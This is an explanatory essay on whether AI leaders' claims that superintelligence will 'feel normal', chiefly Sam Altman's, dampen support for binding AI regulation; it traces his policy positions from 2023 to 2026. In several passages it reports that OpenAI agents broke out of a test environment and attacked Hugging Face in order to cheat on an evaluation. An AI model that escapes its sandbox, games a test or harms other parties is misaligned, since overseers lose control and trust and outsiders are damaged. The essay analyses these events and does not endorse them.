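# Do "it will feel normal" claims about superintelligence calm the public and weaken the case for regulation?

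## The claim that superintelligence will feel normal, and why it is called reassurance

A gradualness claim is a statement that people will experience the arrival of very advanced AI as a series of manageable steps, with daily life going on much as before. The claim is usually about superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Sometimes it is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as humans across most intellectual work, though definitions vary by speaker. Some leaders of AI companies have made such claims, most prominently Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman conceded that the coming decade sounds hard to take in, then added that "probably living through it will feel impressive but manageable".

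Critics call such claims reassurance, and they mean it as an accusation. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he found it hard not to interpret Altman's essay as essentially saying "so don't regulate me". The phrase is Mowshowitz's paraphrase, and Altman wrote nothing of the kind. Defenders of such statements think that they counter panic and hasty law. The two sides disagree about whether claims of gradual change calm the public, or the officials who write the rules, enough to weaken regulation. Whether the change will in fact be gradual is a separate question, since a forecast's accuracy does not determine whether it calms people.

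### Capabilities, effects and feelings

The word "gradual" can describe the machines, the society around them, or the state of mind of the people living through the change. Altman's essay touches on all three, and people who argue about it often conflate them.

The claim about machines is that capabilities grow smoothly, without sudden jumps. Altman writes that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". Anything that doubles at a steady rate looks this way. If some measure of capability doubles every year and stands at 1 today, it stood at 1/8 three years ago and will reach 8 in three years. It gained 7/8 over the last three years and will gain 7 over the next three, which is eight times as much. The ratio is the same in every later year, so the future always looks steep. But smooth growth need not be slow. By year three, the gain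 over the following three years will be 56. Altman himself imagines AI letting researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, which would be ten or 120 times the present pace.

The claim about society is that effects spread slowly, because firms, schools and hospitals take years to adopt what laboratories can already do. Altman comes close to this claim when he writes that people probably won't adopt a new social contract all at once. James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster economic growth, leans towards it in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, because important technologies have taken a while to move from the lab to the market and raise productivity. At the time, he saw no sign of a very fast transition in broad economic data, business adoption or financial markets. That is evidence only that effects spread slowly, and Pethokoukis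 thought Altman's timetable for the technology itself might be too short.

Altman argues from what has happened so far that people experience the change as normal. After some initial shock, he writes, most people are "pretty used to" AI that would once have amazed them, and "wonders become routine".

The claim that superintelligence will feel normal could be true even if AI capability jumped and the effects spread through society within weeks. Suppose a company trains a model that is far better than any before it at judging loans, insurance claims and medical referrals, and within two months most banks, insurers and hospitals have handed those decisions over to it. A customer still opens the same app, waits the same few seconds and reads an answer in the same polite wording, so she would truthfully tell a pollster that nothing much had changed.

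Events in July 2026 were a little like this. OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Later that month Altman told a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and progress becomes impossible to predict. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman's version begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. These events match the invented case only loosely, because one attack does not establish a jump in capability, let alone a rapid change in society. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that the models were pursuing a task that humans had set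 and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Still, a person would have learned very little about the state of AI that month from how her own week had felt.

Progress can also be smooth and slow without feeling normal. It will not feel normal to a translator whose trade disappears over ten years, and Altman expects "whole classes of jobs going away".

The case for regulation rests mainly on what the systems can do and what they do to people, whereas Altman's sentence, read strictly, is about how the change will feel. "It will feel manageable" is a weaker claim than "it will be manageable", and a listener who infers the second from the first has mistaken a prediction about people's feelings for one about risk.

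### Reassurance, binding rules and urgency

Reassurance is a message that lowers, or is meant to lower, the audience's sense that a danger calls for action now. An optimist who promises a wonderful future only if Congress acts this year is not offering reassurance, but someone who predicts catastrophe in eighty years is, because the prediction makes legislation this year seem less urgent. Altman's essay is mixed. He writes that "we do need to solve the safety issues" and that the sooner the world starts discussing the broad bounds on AI, the better, but he also closes with the hope of passing "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence.

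Binding regulation means rules with legal force and penalties, such as California's Senate Bill 53, enacted on 29 September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), only the state's Attorney General can seek.

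A year later to the day, six companies signed a voluntary commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the other three. The accord is not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves.*"

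The accord and the California law set many of the same expectations for companies, but they differ in what happens when a company fails to meet them. The California legislature noted in the bill that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and then made it a civil violation for a large developer to break its own framework. Much of the argument over regulation is about whether to turn promises that companies can revise when they become inconvenient into ones that a state can enforce.

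Regulatory urgency is how soon and how strongly people think binding regulation is needed. It is narrower than concern about AI or support for rules, since a person may favour rules and be in no hurry for them. The public and officials can differ in their urgency. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. This suggests urgency but doesn't measure it, because the question doesn't separate voters who object to a data center down the road from those who fear superintelligence. Officials also differ widely among themselves. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents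 to Congress within 48 hours, while the Trump administration has opposed binding safety mandates.

### The causal claim in four steps

The charge that gradualness claims weaken regulation is a claim about cause and effect, and it has four steps:

1. A leader in the industry makes a gradualness claim.
2. An audience hears that nothing urgent is needed.
3. That audience's alarm, or its demand for action, falls.
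4. Binding rules come later, or come weaker, than they otherwise would.

Each step can fail even if the one before it holds. Nobody disputes that Altman wrote his essay, and Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) puts the essay's readership at nearly 600,000. But his message has since changed. By November 2026 he was calling for limits on how smart superintelligence may get relative to people, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. He was also saying that it would be "very bad" to treat the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

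Altman's text contains no sentence against regulation, so readers who take it to mean that nothing urgent is needed must infer this from his tone, title and emphasis. Pethokoukis, who is not hostile to the industry, read the essay much as Mowshowitz did. He thought Altman was making radical change feel digestible, and wrote, "Make the future feel inevitable rather than threatening, and resistance dissolves." Pethokoukis is claiming both that the message reassures people and that their resistance then falls, but he measures neither. The first doesn't automatically lead to the second, since Mowshowitz also heard a soothing message and it made him argue harder.

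Alarm and demand for action also need to be measured separately. A person may grow calmer about AI and still want rules for it, just as most people are calm about elevators and want them inspected. "Falls" means falls below the level that alarm would have reached without the reassurance. If AI systems keep breaking into other companies' computers, concern may rise every year and still have fallen in this sense.

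A single message is also likely to have little effect on opinion across a whole country. If a statement reached one adult in ten and cut support for new rules by five percentage points among them, national support would drop by half a point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Altman's essay had 600,000 readers, well under one per cent of American adults even if all of them were American. Changing mass opinion would take years of repetition in the news.

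California's Senate Bill 53 was weakened by changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The analysis does not connect these changes with gradualness claims, and bills are weakened or fail for many other reasons. National Law Review lists three obstacles to federal AI law after the 2026 elections: the president's veto, the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and disagreement among Democrats. Any of these could stop a bill even if the public were thoroughly alarmed, so it is hard to attribute the lack of a law to reassuring claims about superintelligence.

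### The public route and the official route

The claim that superintelligence will feel normal can weaken regulation through the public or through officials. In the first case, the public becomes less alarmed and presses less for rules, so legislators who follow their voters pass fewer or weaker ones. In the second, officials adopt the claim's language and reasoning directly, which affects whether they pass laws, and public opinion plays no part.

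Influencing officials directly requires reaching far fewer people than calming the public. A few dozen people in the White House, congressional committees and state capitals decide most of what happens to an AI bill, and company leaders meet them in person. Opinion polls would also miss this kind of influence. An official who hears that the change will be gradual may become less worried. Another may have opposed regulation from the start and use the claim as a respectable reason, which makes inaction easier to defend without reducing anyone's alarm. In that case the industry supplies framing, which means presenting an issue so that some of its features stand out and others recede. When David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, announced that the companies that signed the White House accord were "accepting responsibility" for safety, he framed a set of unenforceable promises as a sign that the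 problem was being handled well. Showing that he took this framing from the companies would require separate evidence.

The two routes may also have opposite effects. In late 2026 a large share of American voters told pollsters that AI had mattered to their vote, under an administration that had resisted binding safety rules. Evidence that the public is not calm therefore counts against the public route but not the official one.

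### Intent and effect

Whether a speaker intends to reassure people is a separate question from whether people are reassured. Altman may believe everything in his essay and still have persuaded readers that regulation can wait. Or he may have written it to calm the debate and failed.

Pethokoukis called Altman's essay "a strategically-timed counternarrative to mounting AI anxiety", published after Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, had warned of mass unemployment. He also guessed that Altman knew of a Pew survey in which only 17 per cent of Americans viewed AI positively, against 56 per cent of experts. His suspicion has some force, because Altman runs OpenAI and gains from a relaxed public, but Altman may instead have thought the anxiety was mistaken and said so when it peaked. Pethokoukis himself read the essay as a serious piece, meant to inform as well as persuade.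 Even proof that Altman meant to calm the public would not show whether the essay did so.

California's Senate Bill 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The legislature's analysis lists that exemption among the changes that narrowed the bill. A sincere and reasonable forecast would therefore be lawful even if it made the public complacent. That is probably the right legal rule, but it means that court cases under the act will reveal little about how such forecasts affect the public.

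### Which evidence bears on which step

Comparing leaders' statements with the rules they asked for at the time can establish whether the message exists and how much it has changed. Disaster research on normalcy bias (the tendency to take signs of danger for signs that things are normal) can test whether people facing an unclear threat take calm words as permission to wait. Past cases in which officials reassured the public about another hazard can show the whole sequence, from reassurance to late or weak rules, in fields that may or may not resemble AI. Experiments that randomly assign people to read different messages about AI can test whether alarm or demand for action falls, at least on the public route and in the short run. Lawmakers' statements can show whether officials hear the message and repeat it, which is the first step in the official route. Changes in opinion and law from 2023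 to 2026 can test whether demand fell and rules came late or weak, but only by comparison with an estimate of what would have happened had the leaders kept quiet.

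## What AI leaders have said and which rules they asked for

Since 2023 Sam Altman has asked governments for strong rules on advanced AI, warned them against strong rules, and then asked for some of them again. Over the same period he went from warning of extinction to predicting a gentle transition, and then moved partway back. If claims of a gradual transition serve to hold off regulation, his calm forecasts should appear at about the same times as his resistance to rules.

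### 2023 and early 2024: a request for licences

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The official transcript, the committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records him saying that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" as models grow more powerful. He suggested that the United States might require licences and tests before companies develop or release models above some threshold of capability. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reported that when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do, Altman proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Under his proposal, the agency could also take licences away.

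Licensing is stronger than anything in California's Senate Bill 53, because under licensing a company needs permission before it builds or releases a model, and a regulator who is unsure can refuse.

At the hearing, Altman asked for a federal licensing agency but spoke calmly about AI, presenting it as a continuation of past technological change, much as he did in his later essay. Senator Richard Blumenthal read him his own earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. He described GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as "a tool, not a creature", which was good at "tasks, not jobs", and he described the history of technology as one long revolution in which people keep moving on to more satisfying work. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who testified beside him,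 pointed out that Altman had still not told the senators his worst fear.

Six days later Altman and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence* (OpenAI, 2023), a plan for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Because the risk might be existential, they wrote, "we can't just be reactive". They wanted an international authority modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a company could deploy its system. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily at first, and individual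 countries could then implement it.

They also suggested that the leading developers might agree, with the authority's backing, to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. If capability by some measure would otherwise double every year, a cap of 50 per cent a year would stretch each doubling to about 20 months. Progress would then be gradual because someone enforced the limit. In 2023 OpenAI gave "smooth integration of these systems with society" as one purpose of coordination, so it treated smoothness as a goal that required institutions.

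OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It compared the risks of the systems that existed then to those of other internet technologies. A sceptic could fairly say that Altman was asking for strict rules on systems that did not yet exist and light ones on the product he was selling. That doesn't make the threshold a bad idea, because a rule aimed at catastrophic risk has to exempt something.

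Altman's other public statements at the time were more alarming. He signed the statement that made reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", and told ABC News that society had "a limited amount of time" to work out how to react to AI and regulate it (Fortune, 2023). In February 2024 he was less dramatic but still wanted rules. He told a Dubai summit by video that he worried more about "very subtle societal misalignments" than killer robots, and he tied the danger to a lack of adequate international regulation (Fortune, 2024).

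Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, gave a calmer message at the 2023 hearing. She told the senators that AI was "just a tool", that "these systems are within our control today", and that there was no need to halt innovation. Alongside this reassurance, IBM asked Congress for narrower rules that would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It still wanted some of these rules to be binding, including compulsory impact assessments for high-risk uses. Montgomery was talking about present AI and did not predict how superintelligence would feel.

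### December 2024 to June 2025: from AGI that matters less to the gentle singularity

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2024, Altman said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and would "matter much less". This is a brief version of the gradualness claim, in which a milestone that people have feared for decades passes and life continues.

Five months later, on 8 May 2025, he returned to the Senate to testify before the Commerce Committee. Tech Policy Press, which published a transcript, summarised him as saying that it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before releasing them. According to Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he instead said it would be disastrous to require government approval before release. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, told Fox Business, in *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,'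 says Ted Cruz*, that all four witnesses had agreed a "heavy-handed" approach to regulation would be disastrous.

These are three different things to reject. Altman is unlikely to have thought vetting itself a disaster, since in 2023 he told senators with some pride that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it. He more likely meant government approval, and a licence is a form of government approval. If so, he had turned against the core of his own proposal. The reversal may be smaller than it looks, because in 2023 he wanted licences only above a threshold, and someone who supports that can still oppose prior approval for the whole industry. But he did not renew his request for even these limited licences at the later hearing.

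Altman was also cool toward milder measures. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses for a yes or no on whether the country needed standards work from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency whose standards are mostly voluntary for companies. The other three witnesses, from the chipmaker AMD, the cloud company CoreWeave and Microsoft, said yes. Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senator Cantwell Q&A*, 2025). Later he supported "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential.

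The reasons Altman gave the committee had little to do with gradual change. In his written statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's time in office, and he called it the most powerful tool ever created. He wrote that the time a computer typically needs to beat humans on a new benchmark had fallen from 20 years to five, and then to one or two. He added that the stakes "could not be higher" because an American version of AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one. At the hearing, he told the senators that AI would be at least as big as the internet. Lisa Su of AMD also put speed first, telling the committee that "we must continue to run faster".

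When Altman argued most openly against prior approval, he made the change from AI sound enormous and close, and he said America would lose a race if it slowed down. That argument can weaken the case for regulation without calming anyone, because it gives alarmed listeners a reason to fear delay more than AI.

*The Gentle Singularity* appeared a month later. Altman opens by writing that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building superintelligence, though so far the result is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He predicts systems that can work out novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that can do real-world tasks in 2027. In the most soothing passage, he writes that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, but in the next paragraph he expects those years to be "wildly different from any time that has come before" in other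 important respects.

The essay's calm rests on the claim that people can adapt to almost anything. Altman adds that the world will be getting rich so quickly that governments can seriously consider policies they could never have afforded. The difficulties he admits include job losses and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people really want over the long term. He lists solving alignment as the first step on the best path forward, so it was still unsolved in June 2025. He also warns that a small misalignment can do a great deal of harm when hundreds of millions of people use a system.

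Altman says society should solve alignment first, and only then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He does not discuss who would judge whether alignment is solved, or what would hold a company back if it wasn't. Two years earlier, his answer to both questions was an inspectorate with the power to restrict deployment.

Altman hardly discusses law in the essay. He mentions "good governance" once, in brackets, as a condition for abundance. He also refers to new policy ideas that wealth will make possible, and to broad bounds that society has to decide on. He does not mention regulators, licences, compulsory tests or penalties. These omissions prove little by themselves, since a short essay on progress for general readers would not normally include detailed legislation, and he had testified on policy the month before.

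"Some things will go really wrong", Altman writes, but "we will learn and adapt quickly". In 2023 he and his colleagues wrote that a reactive approach would not be enough for superintelligence because of the existential risk. Learning from mistakes works when they are survivable, visible and slow enough to correct. A reader who accepts that the transition will be smooth has a reason to think these conditions will be met, and so a reason to wait before regulating. Altman does not draw that conclusion, but the essay supports it better than anything he published in 2023.

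Readers disagreed about whether the essay was calming. Mowshowitz and Pethokoukis found its mood soothing. TechRadar paid more attention to its dates and wrote in 2026 that the essay had made AGI sound as though it might arrive at any moment. It judged that the language of a newer statement of OpenAI's principles had "softened significantly".

### 2026: the turn towards limits

In July 2026, Altman declared on a podcast that the singularity had begun. By then he had also suggested that AGI may already have "whooshed by". Both remarks apply the claim of his 2025 essay to the present.

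Altman's tone changed within weeks. On 2 September he told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". Later that month Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow development of its most powerful systems. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and backed giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported his view that safety had to take priority over business pressure in setting the company's speed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month.

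OpenAI's requests to lawmakers also changed. In October, the Greek outlet Dnews reported in *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that OpenAI wanted a federal framework with consistent safety requirements for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The company was also willing to accept stricter safety standards in state laws than it had been before, and its lobbyists were supporting a bipartisan House bill to put independent safety evaluators inside the leading companies. Dnews noted that these shifts coincided with a series of security incidents involving OpenAI's own agents, including the Hugging Face breach.

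Although Altman backed pacing and a federal framework, he did not support strict rules in general. In an interview with Politico's *Decoded*, published in early October, he said that OpenAI believes "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* quotes him calling this a "lighter-touch" approach. He would refuse a bargain that promised no major hacks, misuse or scams, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with AI. But he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control over AI. He saw "a lot of daylight" between OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Free Press Journal's *Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits*.

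The headlines made this sound like a plea to relax. Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things* reported that he also supported tougher regulation in some areas and objected mainly to rules that might restrict people's access to capable tools. The Brazilian magazine Exame gave the most detail on the rules in *Altman diz que o mundo deve aceitar 'coisas ruins' da IA* (2026). Altman wanted restrictions and tests to concentrate on frontier models and opposed licensing for systems one or two generations behind them, though he conceded that those could cause trouble too. That same week, he told Vanity Fair he wanted openness about incidents, standards that models must meet before release, and liability rules that make companies pay for the harm they cause. He also wanted evaluations to cover models still in training.

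These answers differ less from the 2023 plan than the coverage implied. Both times, Altman wanted rules for the most capable systems and little interference with the rest. The rules themselves changed far more than which systems he wanted them to cover. In May 2023 he asked for licences and inspectors, in May 2025 he argued against prior approval, and by October 2026 he was asking for pre-release standards and liability. If the threshold for the rules rises as the frontier advances, a model that needed testing in 2026 could be exempt two years later, with its abilities unchanged, because newer models had overtaken it.

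In November Altman grew more worried in public. He told the New York Times on 18 November that people could lose control to AI by accident or by design, and that handing over control would be a "terrible idea" (EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). The same month he warned against treating the next four years like the last four. That comes close to retracting the essay, in which he had invited readers to look back over five years of smooth progress and expect more of the same. On ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, he called the original product a "bumbling preview" and wrote that "we need to have some limits in place" (Business Today, *ChatGPT turns 4*).

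### The proposal of 30 November 2026

In a post on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI argued that the wish to keep people in control is a reason both to go on building AI and to cap how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit reported that society could raise the cap as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers should also have to show adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argued that even a system that faithfully follows human intentions might slip out of control if it far exceeded human understanding.

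OpenAI proposed basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, together with other evaluations. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p over the passage. Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it one half has a perplexity of 2. OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ and promised to publish its own progress on it, although rivals could learn from the figures.

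Developers can use perplexity to compare models on the same text, but it does not measure how much smarter than a person a model is. It therefore suits the thresholds better than the limit relative to people, for which OpenAI would need a human baseline. Under OpenAI's plan, the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

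OpenAI declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, which is much stronger language than anything in *The Gentle Singularity*. It also called on other leading developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI proposed shared industry standards, while Amodei, on the same Monday, called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced systems. The 2023 plan had included an authority that could inspect a company and restrict its products, but the 2026 post relies on developers to hold one another to common measures.

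OpenAI said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". Such a company gains from common standards only if its rivals keep to them, and a rival that quietly ignores a voluntary standard gets ahead. This is an old argument for giving rules legal force. By then OpenAI also supported a federal framework, so it may have meant the standards as a first step, as it had in 2023, when it expected companies to adopt voluntarily what governments would later require.

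### Did calm and resistance move together?

Altman's public tone and his position on regulation have loosely moved together. In 2023 he voiced alarm and asked for licences. From the end of 2024 to the middle of 2025 he was calm and resisted prior approval. From September 2026 he renewed both his alarm and his requests. This pattern is suggestive at best, because if his tone and his policy were unrelated, and each were a coin toss in each period, they would still match in all three periods one time in eight.

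The dates also weaken the link between reassuring language and opposition to regulation. Altman asked for a licensing agency on the same morning that he described AI as a mere tool in one long technological revolution. He opposed prior approval at a hearing where he promised AGI within four years. His gentlest essay came a month after that testimony, so it could not have made senators more receptive to it. His strongest warning, in November 2026, came with a proposal addressed to companies. His audience explains his requests at least as much as his tone does. He talked about licences in 2023 to senators who wanted guardrails, and about speed in 2025 to senators who wanted to beat China.

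*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* includes the guess that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a mood that had changed a good deal in two years. The record fits that motive, but it also fits an honest change of mind, first because two years of wide use had gone better than he feared, and then because OpenAI's agents began to break into other people's systems. Requests for rules are no clearer evidence of motive than calm words are. A company that has paused its own training has a commercial interest in rules that slow its competitors, and advisers close to Trump have accused Anthropic of wanting regulation that entrenches large firms. Altman's public statements can't show which explanation is right, though internal papers from OpenAI's policy staff might.

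A list of one leader's statements is even weaker evidence of their effect, because it doesn't show how listeners responded. It can also mislead readers about who influenced whom. At the May 2025 hearing, Cruz praised light-touch regulation and announced a bill to remove barriers to AI before any witness had spoken. Altman then told the committee that he had been "very inspired" by Cruz's remarks, and put his script aside.

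## The critics' argument and the defence

People have argued over Altman's calm forecasts without proof that the forecasts made anyone relax. Critics say that people who are promised gentle change will put off making rules. They think this is dangerous because today's calm is weak evidence about superintelligence, and some of the harms superintelligence might cause would be irreversible. The defenders' arguments vary more. OpenAI has argued that gradual release gives society time to adapt, two Princeton researchers argue that technologies spread slowly whatever their makers say, and several legal scholars worry more about frightened legislatures than about AI.

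### What readers heard in the essay

The critics first claim that readers of *The Gentle Singularity* conclude that nothing needs to be done. Mowshowitz's "so don't regulate me" comes from a longer paraphrase in which he has Altman promise "wonders beyond your imagination with no downsides that can't be easily fixed". Ars Technica also took the essay's thesis to be that AI is all upside.

Pethokoukis heard much the same thing, although he leans towards the gentle forecast. He described Altman's method as "Normalize the supernormal or the extraordinary", and contrasted Altman's line that people "will figure out new things to do" with Amodei's forecast of 20 per cent unemployment. Since a sympathiser and an opponent both heard reassurance, hostility to Altman can't fully explain that reading. But both men write about AI for a living and were looking for an unstated message, which most readers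 don't do.

"All upside" is also a poor summary. Altman admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear, puts solving alignment first in his plan, and asks the world to start discussing the bounds on AI as soon as it can, which on its face is a request for public action. Mowshowitz replied that as soon as Altman might have to join that conversation himself, "he punts, and says 'you first.'" The commentator Matt Yglesias similarly wished that Altman and others would name the policies they had in mind.

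Mowshowitz then partly defended Altman. He argued that some future policies will force people to trade one deeply held value against another, and that anyone who picks a side before they have to invites attack and gains nothing. He called this a strong argument for keeping quiet, though he still thought Altman's plan failed to address the hard questions. Ordinary prudence may therefore explain why the essay doesn't discuss law.

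### Calm before the event

Altman offers the calm of 2025 as a sign that the rest of the transition will be manageable. Mowshowitz called it the "calm before the storm", arguing that the world can look normal when superintelligence is close and still become strange once it is built.

Life has stayed normal since machines learned to hold conversations. This is evidence against forecasts of early upheaval, but it doesn't help decide between a gentle transition and an upheaval that comes with superintelligence. Suppose an observer initially gives 40 per cent to "calm throughout", 40 per cent to "calm until superintelligence, then upheaval", and 20 per cent to "upheaval as soon as machines can hold a conversation". The calm so far was certain under the first two forecasts and had, say, a one in ten chance under the third. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities are now about 49, 49 and 2 per cent,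 so the first two have risen by the same amount.

OpenAI draws on the same experience in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025). When AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, the company found it strange "how much daily life just kept going". It expects day-to-day life to keep feeling "surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress, because the way people live has a lot of inertia. Inertia at least explains why life might feel constant, and it may last for years. But it explains why people change their habits slowly, and a system powerful enough to act without people would not have to wait for them.

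Mowshowitz also doubts that people have got used to AI. He thinks they have found ways to ignore it because they are busy, taking a few easy benefits and leaving the rest. OpenAI calls the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do "immense", which fits his view. If both are right, people feel calm partly because they haven't seen what the systems can do.

### Harms that leave no second try

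Mowshowitz responds to Altman's point about human adaptability by arguing that people cannot adapt to some changes, just as they cannot adapt to decapitation. His examples are changes that deprive people of the resources they need to survive, and competition with something far more capable than they are.

That objection has force only if such harms are a real possibility. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. That figure reflected the astronomers' uncertainty, which further measurements resolved. Narayanan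 and Kapoor also expect dangerous systems to fail early, in low-stakes settings. For example, if a robot told to get paperclips "as quickly as possible" steals them, they expect its makers to shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with an important decision.

Both sides can cite the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's agents misbehaved during an evaluation, the low-stakes setting where Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures to surface, and OpenAI could still shut them down. But the agents damaged another company from inside a test, which is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it.

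A risk that is speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense can still deserve urgent attention. When astronomers estimated a 2 per cent chance of an asteroid impact, they kept measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the parallel and want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main aim of AI policy, which would take money and probably some legislation.

A reader can accept that the change will be gentle without concluding that rules can wait. Cars spread gradually, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades nobody held manufacturers responsible for safety. Today's safety standards took over a century to develop. Gradual change gave regulators plenty of time, but they had steady work to do throughout.

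### The April 2026 proposals and "regulatory nihilism"

A sharper accusation followed when OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper on 6 April 2026. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, called the paper "comms [public relations] work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. He argued that its ideas amounted to fundamental changes to society, which don't happen by themselves, and that OpenAI was not putting its lobbyists or political money behind them.

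OpenAI presented the paper as a response to enormous rather than gradual change. Introducing it in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company wrote that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence, and Altman compared the ideas to the New Deal. If Leicht is right, a company can put off binding rules by calling the change enormous as easily as by calling it gentle. Legislators who believe that only a new social contract is enough may lose interest in an ordinary bill on incident reports.

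OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a newsletter from its global affairs team, lists eleven ideas about the economy and nine about safety and accountability. The economic ideas include a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, taxes that fall more on capital, and benefits that follow workers from job to job. The safety and accountability ideas include a system for companies to report failures and near-misses to the authorities, coordinated plans for containing a dangerous model, legal limits on how governments use AI, and audits before and after release for "a narrow set of highly capable models" that threaten national security.

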